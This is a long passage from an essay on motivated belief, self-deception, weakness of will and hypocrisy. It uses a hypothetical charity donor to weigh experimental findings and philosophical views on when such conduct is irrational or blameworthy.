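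Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reproduced every result exactly from the original data and code. They could not fully check how well the results hold under other methods of analysis, because some data on individual participants was missing.

Many convenient beliefs outside the laboratory could still be honest conclusions from what a person already thought. If the donor has always considered the gala charity excellent, she has some reason to doubt a report that calls it poor. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to rule out this explanation. In the donor's case, an experimenter would first ask her for a guess about the charity that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. A source that may or may not be reliable would then tell her that the true figure is higher or lower than her guess. Since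 she considered both equally likely, neither message gives her a reason to trust the source more or less. If she trusts it more when it says "higher" than when it says "lower", her wishes can explain the difference, but her earlier beliefs can't. Thaler found this pattern with news about politically divisive subjects such as immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

### Learning about farm animals

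These experiments mostly involve choices that participants had never faced before, but Raphael Epperson and Andreas Gerster studied the everyday choice of what to eat. In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (2026), they offered students information about how animals live on intensive farms, then recorded what the students ate in the laboratory and at university canteens.

The following figures come from an earlier version in Epperson's dissertation, *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2021). About 30% of the students put a negative value on the information, meaning they would rather not have it even for free. Receiving it reduced the share of students who chose meat by about 12 percentage points in the laboratory and by 6 to 9 points in the canteens.

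Students who wanted to avoid the information responded to it particularly strongly, though the dissertation calls the evidence for this suggestive, while the 2026 paper states it more firmly. If these students had wanted to avoid the information because they didn't care about animals, it should have had little effect on them. More likely, they expected it to make them feel they ought to eat less meat, and they wanted to keep eating it. The Indonesian seaweed farmers, by contrast, had no reason to avoid the evidence they overlooked.

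But within two weeks, the avoiders were choosing meat as often as before. They may have forgotten what they learned, or found reasons to discount it. Or they may have still believed that they should eat less meat but given in to temptation at lunch, which would be weakness of will. The canteen records can't distinguish these explanations. Offering the avoiders a commitment device like the sobriety payments in Chennai might help to do so. It could be a prepaid card that buys only vegetarian meals.

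If the donor were like these students, the figures for Charity A would affect her giving most right after she saw them. An observer who saw her next gift might conclude that she had been honestly mistaken about the charities, then have to reconsider when she returned to the gala the following spring.

### Whether a motivated mistake is sincere

If people stop making a mistake when it no longer benefits them, the mistake had a motive, but they may still have believed it. Someone who adds up wrongly to keep more money might know the right total and pretend to be confused, or she might stop checking when she reaches an answer she likes and sincerely think it correct. The errors would disappear in both cases if she had nothing to gain, so removing the benefit doesn't reveal which she did. Exley and Kessler's image estimates have the same limitation, because they combine the wish to look good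 to others with the wish to look good to oneself.

The coin experiments have led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether hypocrites deceive themselves. Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, says that people can fully succeed in seeming moral without making the sacrifices morality requires only if they deceive themselves, and that the experiments contain evidence of such self-deception. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in a third paper called *Moral hypocrisy*, found that people would let a supposedly fair coin decide how much money they received only if they could fudge the result. An earlier version of that paper takes this as a sign that hypocrites do not deceive themselves, since a person who sincerely meant to obey the coin would have no reason to care whether she could cheat.

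This is good evidence against the simple view that people sincerely plan to be fair and then misread the coin. It doesn't rule out the kind of divided mind Davidson describes, in which a person's knowledge that she could cheat affects her choice without her admitting it to herself. Batson's evidence also has a weakness, since the coin flippers lost nothing by telling a researcher they had acted morally, and their high ratings might have been part of the pretence.

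The missing measure is what people privately say they believe when a wrong answer costs them money. The contestants in Munich overrated how well they had done even when they faced this penalty, so their overconfidence looks sincere.

*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020) reports five experiments in which people tended to recall being more generous than they had been, even when they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The errors came mainly from people who had given less than they themselves considered fair, and occurred only when people felt responsible for what they had done, and so had a reason to want a better memory of it. The bonus makes pretence unlikely, and the role of responsibility makes an honest lapse of memory unlikely, so self-deception is the best explanation. The people who fell short of their own standards were also less confident in their memories than the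 others, perhaps because some of them suspected the truth, as Mele's theory allows.

Memory errors don't always flatter the person remembering. In *The Psychological Consequences of Advice Giving* (2026), researchers asked people to recall selfish or altruistic advice they had given. Advisers were more likely to misremember their selfish advice when altruism would have cost little, which fits the theory, since such selfishness is hard to justify. But when altruism was expensive, advisers who had often been altruistic remembered being altruistic less often than they had been. The researchers suggest that this may help people manage regret. That is possible, but if researchers attribute flattering errors to one motive and unflattering errors to another, they need to state in advance which error they expect.

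Paying people to report their beliefs accurately also has limits. Someone may care more about her self-image than about a small bonus, and report what she wishes were true without quite believing it. In the hidden-information game, a person who didn't click to see the payments may not believe anything false about them, since she can correctly say that a conflict is as likely as not. If she has deceived herself, it is about why she didn't look, and researchers have no known answer to check that against.

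An experiment could test whether donors are deceived about a charity or about themselves. A researcher could give the same reports on two charities to people who have heard of neither, and tell half of them that donors to one will be guests at a gala. Everyone then privately estimates how many lives each charity saves, and earns money for accuracy. If the people expecting a gala overrate that charity more than the others do, they have a sincere but motivated belief about the charities. If they estimate correctly and choose it even though it saves fewer lives, they are not deceived about the charities, though they may be pretending or weak-willed. To learn whether they are deceived about themselves, the researcher could pay them for correctly predicting which charity they would choose if the gala were cancelled, then cancel it and see which they choose.

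## When the charge of irrationality holds

If experiments like these revealed exactly what the donor wanted and believed, an observer could judge whether she was irrational by checking whether her gift fit her goals and whether her beliefs fit her evidence.

### The donor's choice in numbers

Suppose a gift to Charity A brings the donor 1 unit of standing and a gift to the gala brings her 8. Her money still saves 0.2 lives at Charity A and 0.01 at the gala. Each gift's score is the number of lives it saves times the value she puts on a life, plus the units of standing it brings times the value she puts on a unit of standing. The units are invented, so only the comparison between the two scores matters.

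| What she values and believes | Charity A | Gala |
|---|---|---|
| Professed weights (100 per life, 0 for standing), true figures | 20 | 1 |
| Operative weights (20 per life, 1 per unit of standing), true figures | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 |
| Professed weights, but she thinks the gala saves 0.3 lives | 20 | 30 |

The knowing hypocrite is aware that the operative weights are her own. Her choice scores 8.2 on those weights and the alternative scores 5, so she has chosen well, and her fault is lying about her reasons.

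The self-deceived donor gets the same 8.2, but she sincerely believes her weights are 100 and 0. If she accepted the true figures, she would have to admit that by her own account she was choosing 1 over 20. She can avoid this by overrating the gala or never looking at the figures.

The weak-willed donor accepts the true figures and concludes, by the professed weights, that Charity A is better by 20 to 1, but gives to the gala anyway. The mistaken donor also judges by the professed weights, but she expects 30 from the gala and gets 1. Like the woman who mistook petrol for gin, she is irrational only if she mishandled her evidence, for instance by leaving an independent evaluation unread on her desk.

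| Donor | Choice | Belief | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing hypocrite | Serves her goals | True, though she misleads others | Coherent |
| Self-deceived | Serves her operative goal | False about herself, against the evidence | Coherent only while she overrates the gala or avoids the figures |
| Weak-willed | Fails by her own standard | True | Breaks with her own judgement |
| Mistaken about the charities | Right, given what she believes | False, but irrational only if she mishandled the evidence | Coherent |
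| Misjudged by the observer | Serves her professed goal, because her friends give to Charity A on her advice | True | Coherent |

### What coherence requires

The last column of the table relies on two requirements. The first is means-end coherence, which says that a person who intends an end and believes she must take a certain step to achieve it must also intend that step. If the donor intends to save as many lives as she can with her $1,000 and believes that only a gift to Charity A will do that, she is incoherent unless she intends to give to Charity A. The second is that people must intend to do what they judge they ought, all things considered, to do.

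Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with breaking these requirements. As *coherence as competence* explains, some think that a person who intends an end but not the means has contradictory beliefs. On this view, someone who intends to save as many lives as possible thereby believes that she will. But she also believes that she won't unless she gives to Charity A, and that she won't give to it. This explanation fits her better than someone who intends to keep to a diet but doubts that he will.

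They also disagree about what the second requirement demands. Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, compares two versions:

- Narrow scope: if you judge that you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

On the narrow version, a person who has made the judgement can comply only by forming the intention, whereas on the wide version she can also comply by giving up the judgement. John Broome prefers the wide version because a foolish judgement shouldn't be able to justify itself. If a fortune-teller persuades the donor that she ought to give her house to the gala, the narrow version implies that rationality now requires her to intend to do so. Niko Kolodny instead avoids this problem by denying that people always have a reason to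 do what rationality requires. He thinks that people can reason from a judgement to an intention, but that revising a judgement to suit an intention is wishful thinking.

Kolodny's worry applies to the donor. If she decides that Charity A was never much good, she is no longer acting against her judgement, but she may have become coherent only by deceiving herself. Coherence alone therefore doesn't make someone rational, because her beliefs also have to fit her evidence.

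### Beliefs that cost their owner little

Caplan thinks it can make sense for people to hold beliefs that don't fit their evidence. Reason's *Rational Irrationality* quotes a 1999 abstract in which he calls irrationality "a good like any other", which people choose more of when it harms them less. A mistake about politics or religion does almost no harm to the person who makes it, so Caplan expects people to be especially irrational about those subjects.

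The blog post *Is Your Rationality on Standby?* reproduces his account of how this works. People reason well about subjects that don't stir their emotions. On subjects that do, they watch for questions on which a false belief would do them serious material harm. They raise their standards for those questions and otherwise believe whatever makes them feel best.

Caplan's theory fits the self-deceived donor well. Given her operative weights, the gala is the better choice whether it saves 0.01 lives or 0.3, so overrating it doesn't change what she does. For the mistaken donor, whose professed weights really are hers, the same error means saving one life instead of a possible 20. But that loss falls on strangers and doesn't make her any poorer, so the theory suggests that even a sincere altruist may be careless about charities.

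In *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Jeffrey Friedman gives a simpler reason why the public disagrees with economists. Most people have never heard the economists' arguments, which are counterintuitive anyway. The donor's mistake about the charities may be just as innocent. The case of the Indonesian seaweed farmers supports Friedman, because they kept using the wrong pod size even though it lost them money. If people can keep making mistakes that lose them money because they aren't paying attention, we can't assume that they keep making mistakes that do them little harm because those mistakes are comforting.

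Friedman later made a stronger objection, which Caplan quotes in Cato Unbound's *why not irrationality* (2006). He finds the idea of choosing a false belief incoherent, because nobody needs an incentive to believe what he thinks is true and nobody can believe what he thinks is false. Caplan's account of the lookout answers this, since people only have to relax before they find the truth, much as Mele's self-deceivers do, rather than see it and then reject it.

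Critics have also questioned whether people can sensibly choose to remain ignorant of things they know nothing about. Caplan answers in *Reply to My Critics* that people usually know what category such a thing belongs to. Most people don't fall for the first spam email they receive, because even if they have never heard of spam, they have heard of fraud. Similarly, the donor can guess roughly what an evaluation of the gala might contain without reading it.

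People don't always seem to know when a mistake will have little effect on them. One vote almost never decides an election, yet many voters avoid minor parties for fear of wasting theirs. They act as if their votes might matter, so it is doubtful that they form political beliefs carelessly because they have noticed that being wrong won't hurt them.

Even if Caplan is right, the donor's belief is still irrational, because she holds it against the evidence. Her habit of not checking may be rational, given what she wants. She can't show that she cares about the truth just by saying so, and Caplan accepts that he can't either. In *a deleted scene* (Econlib, 2008), he considers the charge that he is emotionally invested in his own theory. He could list times when he gave up a comforting belief, but he calls such reassurances "cheap talk" and doubts that they should convince a rational outsider.

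### When the impulse is wiser than the judgement

The weak-willed donor seems to be the clearest case of irrationality, because she fails to meet her own standard. But the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that people are sometimes more rational when they act against their judgement than they would be if they followed it.

Arpaly's best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. Two armed slave hunters ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth but can't, says that the man is white, and goes back feeling that he has done wrong. Harman (2007) explains in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly’s Unprincipled Virtue* that, on Arpaly's reading, Huck has noticed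 that Jim is a person like himself and acts for that reason, although he couldn't state it.

Another of Arpaly's examples involves no moral question. Emily is doing a doctorate in chemistry and thinks she ought to continue. Over time she notices many ways chemistry doesn't suit her, but she never puts them into words. One day she quits, thinking she is probably being weak-willed. Arpaly thinks it is more rational for her to quit than to stay, because her impulse reflects things that her judgement leaves out.

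A commenter on the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), which defends Arpaly, objects that nobody can be rational in rejecting her own best guess about what to do. The post's author replies with the example of a depressed new mother who concludes that she ought to abandon her baby but can't bring herself to do it. She loves the child, who will bring her great joy, and her friends would be relieved that she hadn't acted on her conclusion.

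Arpaly distinguishes a theory of rationality from an instruction manual, and she isn't advising people to ignore their conclusions. No manual could usefully tell a person to do the opposite of what she decides is best. Harman thinks some advice does follow. People who feel inclined to act against their considered judgement shouldn't assume the inclination is irrational, since they may have good reasons they haven't put into words. If they then decide to trust the inclination, they have changed their judgement and are no longer acting against it.

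Hinchman replies to Arpaly on similar grounds. He holds that acting against one's judgement is always incoherent, and that Arpaly overlooks the possibility of giving up the judgement. Suppose you decide to invite a new romantic interest away for the weekend, reach for the phone and then pull back. You may simply be afraid, or you may sense that you are a poor judge of the matter at the moment and start to reconsider, even though you have no new reason against calling.

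Hinchman thinks that when people can't form an intention they consider justified, dropping the judgement that supports it can be good reasoning, provided they do so out of reasonable distrust and not out of forgetfulness or perversity. Kolodny's charge of wishful thinking doesn't apply to such cases, because it concerns people who cling to an intention they consider unfounded. Rationality requires the people in Hinchman's cases only to resolve the conflict, whether by acting on the judgement or by abandoning it.

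Arpaly and Hinchman disagree less about Emily than they first seem to. Arpaly says that quitting is more rational than staying. Hinchman asks whether Emily is coherent, and she isn't until she changes her mind about chemistry. She can be incoherent on the day she quits and still be more rational than if she had stayed.

Not everyone can answer the charge of irrationality in Hinchman's way. John Brunero's *Rational Akrasia* (2013) rejects several arguments that acting against one's judgement can be rational. It makes an exception for a person who can't give up a belief about what she ought to do, even though she admits the evidence doesn't support it. Someone with a strict upbringing, for example, might be unable to stop believing that she ought to give away everything she owns. If she knows she has no good grounds for the belief, it seems reasonable for her to keep her house.

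The gala donor's reluctance to support Charity A could also be wise, perhaps because she has half noticed that its reports are inconsistent. If so, a thorough audit that clears the charity should remove her reluctance. If it doesn't, she is probably responding to something else, such as the thought of missing her friends. She has also faced the same conflict every spring without changing her judgement or acting on it. Hinchman would call that irrational, and Arpaly could excuse it only if the donor's impulse reflected better reasons than her judgement did.

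### Honest people who look like hypocrites

An observer can also be too quick to call someone a hypocrite. In 2007, President George W. Bush commuted the prison sentence of Lewis Libby, a former official convicted of obstructing justice. Bush's administration was pressing for mandatory minimum sentences at the time, so critics accused him of holding his staff to a different standard from everyone else. Rai and Holyoak, in *The Rational Hypocrite*, point out that Bush may have sincerely thought Libby's case was different, for instance because he believed Libby had acted out of patriotism. If so, he was applying one standard consistently, even if he was wrong about Libby.

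Rai and Holyoak base this on a theory of how people evaluate weak arguments. *The rationality of informal argumentation* proposes that the strength of many supposed fallacies depends on their content. For example, the argument that legalising cocaine would lead to legal heroin is more persuasive than the argument that legalising marijuana would, because cocaine seems more like heroin. Rai and Holyoak suggest that a charge of hypocrisy likewise depends on how similar two cases seem, so an accuser and the accused can disagree about it without either being dishonest or illogical. Stancu (2026), in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, describes the theory as one of several very different approaches to slippery slope arguments.

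In Rai and Holyoak's first experiment, 59 volunteers rated two decisions from 1 (not hypocritical at all) to 7 (completely hypocritical). In one story, a judge reduced an embezzler's sentence while other convicts served longer. Some volunteers read that the other convicts had committed monetary crimes such as theft, and some read that they had committed violent crimes. In the other story, a law let pregnant women consume caffeine but not alcohol, and the researchers varied how similar the effects of caffeine and alcohol were. The average rating was 4.54 when the cases were similar and 3.27 when they weren't.

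The second experiment kept the cases the same and varied what the decision-maker stood to gain. In one case, a governor who strongly supported minimum sentences could reduce a drunk driver's sentence from seven years to three. The average rating was 5.64 among the 22 people who read that the driver's family was rich and would probably become large donors, and 3.58 among the 24 who read that his family wasn't rich and wouldn't become large donors.

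It is reasonable for observers to treat a possible gain as evidence. Suppose they think at first that the governor is as likely to be corrupt as honest. If the family is rich, a corrupt governor has an 80% chance of reducing the sentence and an honest one a 20% chance. Once he reduces it, the probability that he is corrupt is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

If the family is poor, a corrupt governor has nothing to gain from reducing the sentence and is no more likely to do so than an honest one, so the probability stays at 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same decision can reasonably look worse when the decision-maker profits from it.

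The experiments show that accusers respond to similarity and self-interest roughly as the theory predicts. Rai and Holyoak studied only the accusers, so the experiments don't show that the people accused are often honest. In the first experiment, the less similar cases also differed in how much harm they involved, so similarity may not explain the whole difference in responses.

The donor might criticise a colleague for giving to an opera house while she herself gives to the gala. She is consistent if she sincerely thinks that even a weak medical charity belongs in a different class from opera. But her interests could be shaping which causes she sees as similar. Shea's test would be whether she still drew the distinction once her friends started going to opera benefits.

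### Whether a suitable goal can excuse anything

The knowing hypocrite escapes the charge of irrationality because the gala serves a goal she doesn't admit to. A critic could object that we can find a goal to excuse any act. If the donor burned her $1,000, we could say she wanted to burn money. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes the objection harder to dismiss, since any set of values fits a person's conduct if we assume a suitable way of acting on them. "She isn't irrational, only a hypocrite" would then be true of everybody, including the weak-willed donor, and would therefore be uninformative.

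The defence is informative only if there is evidence for the goal besides the act that it is supposed to excuse. The operative weights of 20 and 1, for example, make predictions about gifts that the donor hasn't yet made. If she knows the true figures and nothing else changes, she should switch to Charity A in any of these situations:

- The gala loses its prestige and brings her less than 4.8 units of standing.
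- Charity A starts publishing its donors' names and brings her more than 4.2 units.
- Charity A becomes able to save more than 0.36 lives with her money.

Nobody could measure her weights so precisely, but an observer could check whether changes in standing and in lives saved move her in the right direction. If neither affects her, the weights are wrong. If her goal is "giving to this particular gala", nothing on the list should move her, and an observer can test that too. But an observer who changes the goal after each surprise can't claim to have explained her conduct, so they have to say what she wants before they see what she does next.

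The goal also has to explain her conduct better than its rivals do, including more modest ones. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke 2020) shows how easy it is to skip this step. Arpaly thinks Huck protects Jim because he has unconsciously recognised him as a person. But Huck would also have lied to the slave hunters if he had sensed only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. Clarke prefers this second explanation because of what Huck does later. When Jim is locked in a cabin and could easily be freed, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's plan to draw out the escape for three weeks. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth. Arpaly could reply that Huck had lost sight of what he once recognised, but Clarke's explanation doesn't need that extra assumption.

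Habit or simple enjoyment of the party, rather than a wish for standing, might explain the donor's behavior. Removing the benefit, or watching whether she looks for new ways to be noticed, can help an observer tell these motives apart. But even clear evidence that she wants standing shows only that she has a hidden motive. To call her a knowing hypocrite, the observer also needs evidence that she is aware of that motive, such as a remark to her sister that she only goes to be seen.

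People can still be irrational by these standards. Suppose the donor privately pays $20 each January to set up a standing order to Charity A, and another $20 each April to cancel it before any money goes out. The April payment is a mistake on her professed weights, and the January payment is a mistake on her operative weights. Even if her weights change with the seasons, after a few years she can predict the change. She should then make the order impossible to cancel if she judges by her January weights, or never set it up if she judges by her April weights. Paying both fees every year serves neither goal. The employees who left their employers' pension contributions unclaimed may be a real example.

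### Rational for whom

Conduct can benefit a person's genes without serving any of her own goals. That benefit doesn't make the donor's choices rational, and it gives her no evidence that a flattering belief is true. Suppose that genes spread in proportion to social standing alone, so that the gala scored 8 for them and Charity A scored 1. The weak-willed donor's genes would gain the same advantage from the gala, but she would still be acting against her own judgement by choosing it.

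A belief can also benefit a group at the expense of the person who holds it. A soldier convinced that he can't be killed may die leading a charge that wins the battle. His regiment gained from his belief, but he had no evidence for it, and it served him badly if he wanted to live.

The reverse can happen too, when each person chooses rationally and the group does worse. Suppose 1,000 donors have the operative weights and care equally about every life saved, whoever saves it. A donor who switches to Charity A alone saves 0.19 more lives, worth 3.8 to her, and loses 7 units of standing, so she does better staying with the gala. If all 1,000 switched, they would save 190 more lives, worth 3,800 to each of them, and each would still lose 7. No single donor is irrational to stay, but even two would benefit from agreeing to switch together, since each would gain 7.6 and lose 7.

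## How to answer and judge people in each case

An agreement to leave the gala together helps only donors who care about saving lives and know how little the gala achieves. Other donors would need different help, depending on why they give to the gala.

### What would change her giving

If she is mistaken about the charities, someone should show her the figures. How they present them can matter, since the Indonesian seaweed farmers changed their methods only after researchers summarised the results from their own plots.

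The weak-willed donor needs help to act, such as a standing order to Charity A. A small penalty for cancelling it might not be enough. Most of the savers in John's experiment chose their own penalties, then missed their deposits and lost the money.

The pretending donor would switch to Charity A if giving there brought her enough social status, for instance because the charity published its donors' names. Neither the figures nor the standing order would get her to switch.

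The self-deceived donor is harder to help, because she may respond to the figures with a new justification. Before showing her the figures, a friend could ask how many lives a charity would have to save for her to donate to it. She might then find it more awkward to decide that the numbers don't matter.

Publishing donors' names could attract the pretending, self-deceived and weak-willed donors, since the wish for standing influences all three. It would not help the mistaken donor, who needs only the figures. An outsider who can't tell which kind of donor they are dealing with should try both, starting with the figures. These are easy to provide, and the donor's reaction to them can help show which kind she is.

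### Living up to an ideal or admitting to less

In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, Hanson says that people who discover their own hypocrisy can resolve it either by starting to live up to their ideals or by admitting that they care about those ideals less than they thought. Most people try the first and believe they have succeeded, but Hanson thinks they mostly deceive themselves further. He imagines someone who concedes that hypocrites give to charities that do little good. She insists that her own charity really helps because she read an article about it, but those hypocrites could easily say the same about theirs.

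Hanson thinks that young people are better at making themselves want what they think they should want, and that everyone overestimates this ability. He also asks whether self-honesty helps people achieve their other ideals. It should help them put their resources into the ideal instead of appearances, but it takes willpower, which leaves less for everything else. He guesses that people who become more honest will mostly admit to low motives, because that is easier than acquiring high ones.

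The donor could do some of both. Suppose she admits to herself that she goes to the gala to be seen, and realises that a $200 ticket would serve that purpose as well as a $1,000 gift. If she sends the other $800 to Charity A, her money saves 0.162 lives (0.16 through Charity A and 0.002 through the gala) instead of 0.01. Admitting the lower motive brings her much closer to the ideal. This wouldn't work if her friends compared the size of their gifts.

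Yudkowsky replied that he kept the ideals he had chosen, whatever caused his actions, and had to enforce his decision. This seems right for the weak-willed donor, who doesn't have to conclude from ten galas that she never cared about saving lives. It also suits a self-deceived donor who learns why she gives and is ashamed of it. But the pretending donor could repeat his words without meaning them.

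If the donor says her ideals are unchanged, we can check whether she is willing to "enforce" them by doing something that makes her next gift more likely to go to Charity A. If she repeats the claim each year but never takes such a step, Hanson's second option describes her better.

### What outsiders can ask for

Hidden motives and innocent failure can be mixed, as when one part of a person wants to help others and another wants to look nice. Grace thinks it is still clear that outsiders should support the part that wants to help, because other people benefit from it.

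They are also in a good position to do so, because she has to look nice to them. Grace advises them to insist on more credible evidence of altruism before they are impressed. The donor's friends could admire gifts to charities with good independent evaluations and be only polite about the gala. Her wish for standing would then push her toward Charity A, whether or not she was aware of that wish.

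But her friends go to the gala too. They may not know the figures, and a friend who stops admiring gala gifts might lose some standing herself, so Grace's advice works best when several friends follow it together.

Friends who follow it also have to decide what counts as good evidence. A donor's description of herself is a poor guide to her actual goals. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues conclude in *Being good to look good* that among people who want a good reputation, those who report a more moral character may be harsher on others than on themselves. Better evidence would be that she gives more to charities that save more lives, even when nobody is watching.

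Friends could also become too demanding. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, reports six experiments with 4,732 people on how we judge those who do good for selfish reasons. In one, participants read about a man who volunteers only to impress a woman. They rated his morality lower on a nine-point scale when he served soup in a homeless shelter (4.63) than when he served coffee in a coffee shop (5.33).

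If the donor's friends reacted like this, she might do better to stop giving, and nobody would gain from that. Another of Hafenbrädl's experiments suggests a remedy. Participants read about the owner of a drug company who told investors about her plan to give poor people a drug but kept quiet about the profits she expected. They rated her morality at 6.32, or at 7.19 if the researchers reminded them that she could have chosen not to make the plan. The donor's friends could likewise remember that she could have spent the $1,000 on herself, and still admire a gift to Charity A more.

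### How people judge those who confess

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand, 2017) reports five online studies of what people dislike about hypocrites. In the first, 619 people read about characters discussing misdeeds such as cheating in a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than claiming not to do it.

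In the third study, 451 participants rated their impressions of people who had committed the same minor wrong, such as downloading music illegally. Some of these people had just condemned the behavior, some had falsely denied doing it, and some had said nothing. Hypocrites scored 32.1 on average, liars 36.2 and silent wrongdoers 44.8, with higher scores meaning better impressions. In a replication with 338 people, liars again scored well below silent wrongdoers, but the scores for hypocrites and liars (34.6 and 36.1) did not differ reliably. It is therefore uncertain whether people dislike hypocrites more than liars.

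In the fourth study, some hypocrites admitted that they sometimes did what they condemned. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same things and condemned nobody. In the fifth study, admitting to a different but equally serious misdeed didn't help. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people dislike hypocrites for falsely suggesting that they behave well, and that a confession helps only when it corrects that impression. This fits Bartel's view that deceptive hypocrites do wrong because they deceive, but people could be mistaken about what is wrong.

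The donor's gift can mislead people as a condemnation does, even though she condemns nobody. Hafenbrädl tested this with real money. Each of 1,522 "senders" had 30 cents and could send some of it to a partner. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Some partners had refused to give a bonus to charity until the researchers offered them a larger bonus for donating. When senders learned this, they cut what they sent by an average of 5.6 cents if the partner had mentioned only the donation in a message, but by 2.6 cents if the partner had also disclosed the larger bonus. Being open didn't help partners who had simply refused to donate. Senders cut what they sent by 4.6 cents if such a partner had just wished them a nice day, and by 6.8 cents if the partner had admitted refusing.

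So the pretending donor might lose less than she fears by telling her friends that she comes for the company, though what she confesses to matters. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog, Landy and Levine, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 people. Participants penalised speakers who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and acted on that view, more than hypocrites who took an absolute stand against lying.

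This need not conflict with the results for honest hypocrites, who uphold the standard and admit to falling short of it. The speakers in Huppert and colleagues' studies lowered the standard itself. Hanson's second option is closer to that, since the donor would be admitting that saving lives matters less to her than she had said. She would probably be judged less harshly for confessing to weakness of will, so observers should be a little suspicious when she does.

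She may also seem hypocritical if she makes the same confession every year. In *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, people who expressed guilt about a misdeed and then repeated it seemed more hypocritical than people who had expressed shame, apparently because expressing guilt leads observers to expect a change.

### Whether the self-deceived deserve less blame

Statman argues in *Hypocrisy and self-deception* that we should be more cautious about calling people hypocrites and less harsh towards those who are, because most people who start by pretending end up deceiving themselves. Even if most do, this supports leniency only if self-deception is at least a partial excuse.

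Many people seem to treat it as a weak one. In *To Condemn Is Not to Punish*, von Grundherr, Jauernig and Uhl (2021) asked 344 people to judge players who divided money with a partner. A player could openly take the larger share or let a coin decide. Players who chose the coin unexpectedly got the chance to ignore it and take the larger share. In one version, the partner learned that the player had chosen the coin, so a player who ignored it was a hypocrite. In the other, the partner never heard about the coin, so players could fool only themselves.

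Respondents rated the hypocrites at 20.1 and the self-deceivers at 27.5 on a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (good), and rated both below players who openly took the larger share. They could also punish players with up to ten dull counting tasks, without losing anything themselves. They gave the hypocrites 6.9 tasks on average and the self-deceivers 6.2, which was not significantly more than they gave the openly selfish players.

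These "self-deceivers" are quite different from the donor. Respondents read about a player who chose a fair procedure and then knowingly ignored it, and nothing they read suggested that the player believed the result was fair. The study shows that people dislike a pretence of fairness even when it fools nobody else, but it provides little evidence about how they judge sincere mistakes.

Philosophers disagree about sincere cases, partly because they disagree about what self-deception is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that treating self-deception as intentional helps explain why self-deceivers seem responsible. If the donor set out to fool herself, she is as responsible for that as for anything else she does. If Mele is right and she had no such intention, her responsibility must have some other basis.

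Neil Levy thinks we usually have no grounds for blaming people who deceive themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he regards self-deception as "a kind of mistake". A person who doubts a belief has a reason to check it. But if her desires have removed all doubt, nothing prompts her to check, and it would be unfair to blame her for not doing so.

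Gibson (2020), in *Self-deception as omission*, replies that people can be responsible for failing to check a belief they don't doubt. They aren't to blame if a comforting belief forms automatically, but they are at fault if they leave it alone because it is comforting, when a reasonable look at the evidence would overturn it. Gibson compares this to a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People may feel no doubt about the answer that comes to mind, that the ball costs 10 cents, but they can still do the sum and find that it costs 5 cents.

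Gibson shows that people can check a belief without doubting it, but nobody can check everything they believe. Which beliefs a person ought to check depends partly on what is at stake. In an example by the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford, a shipowner suppresses his doubts about a dilapidated ship and sends it to sea, where it sinks with everyone on board. Levy could blame him too, since he had doubts to suppress. But a shipowner who had never thought about the ship's condition would also be at fault, because other people's lives depended on it. Clifford would blame the owner who suppressed his doubts just as much if the ship had arrived safely. Mike Martin thinks that self-deception is wrong only when it leads to or supports immorality, and in proportion to how bad the result is. On his view, a man who overrates his own singing may do nothing wrong.

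The donor's belief about the gala affects whether strangers live, and she could check it in an afternoon. Levy's excuse might apply to her first gala, but it becomes much weaker once a friend has sent her an independent evaluation and she has left it unread. No one will ever send her an evaluation of her own motives, and an honest effort to examine them might leave her just as wrong. She therefore deserves more blame for not checking the charity than for misjudging herself. She deserves less blame than the pretending donor for misleading her friends, since she told them what she believed.

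### When hypocrisy counts against a claim

People often cite a speaker's conduct to discredit what the speaker says. In *You Don't Believe You!*, Caplan distinguishes two cases. In normative hypocrisy, conduct clashes with a moral view, as when a person who eats meat says that everyone has a duty to be vegan. The usual explanation is that the speaker has a moral failing, which reveals little about whether the duty exists. In positive hypocrisy, conduct clashes with a factual claim, as when a meat-eater says that vegan food is always tastier, cheaper and healthier. Here the usual explanation is that the speaker doesn't believe the claim, which gives others less reason to believe it.

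Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the donor does or doesn't believe that people ought to give wherever they save the most lives. If 80% of those who believe this still give to galas, and 90% of the rest do, her gala gift lowers the probability that she believes it only from 50% to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) = 47%

Now suppose she says that the gala charity saves more lives than any other, but picks Charity A when her aunt asks where a bequest would save the most lives. If 5% of sincere believers would do that, and 80% of other people, the probability that she believes her claim falls from 50% to

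0.05 / (0.05 + 0.8) = 6%

Caplan allows exceptions. If a speaker has long obeyed demanding moral principles, her breaking one is some evidence that she doesn't really accept it, although she may just be slightly less upright than people thought. Positive hypocrisy shows little if the speaker is very stupid or the clash is hard to notice, for instance because she doesn't know that a dish contains meat.

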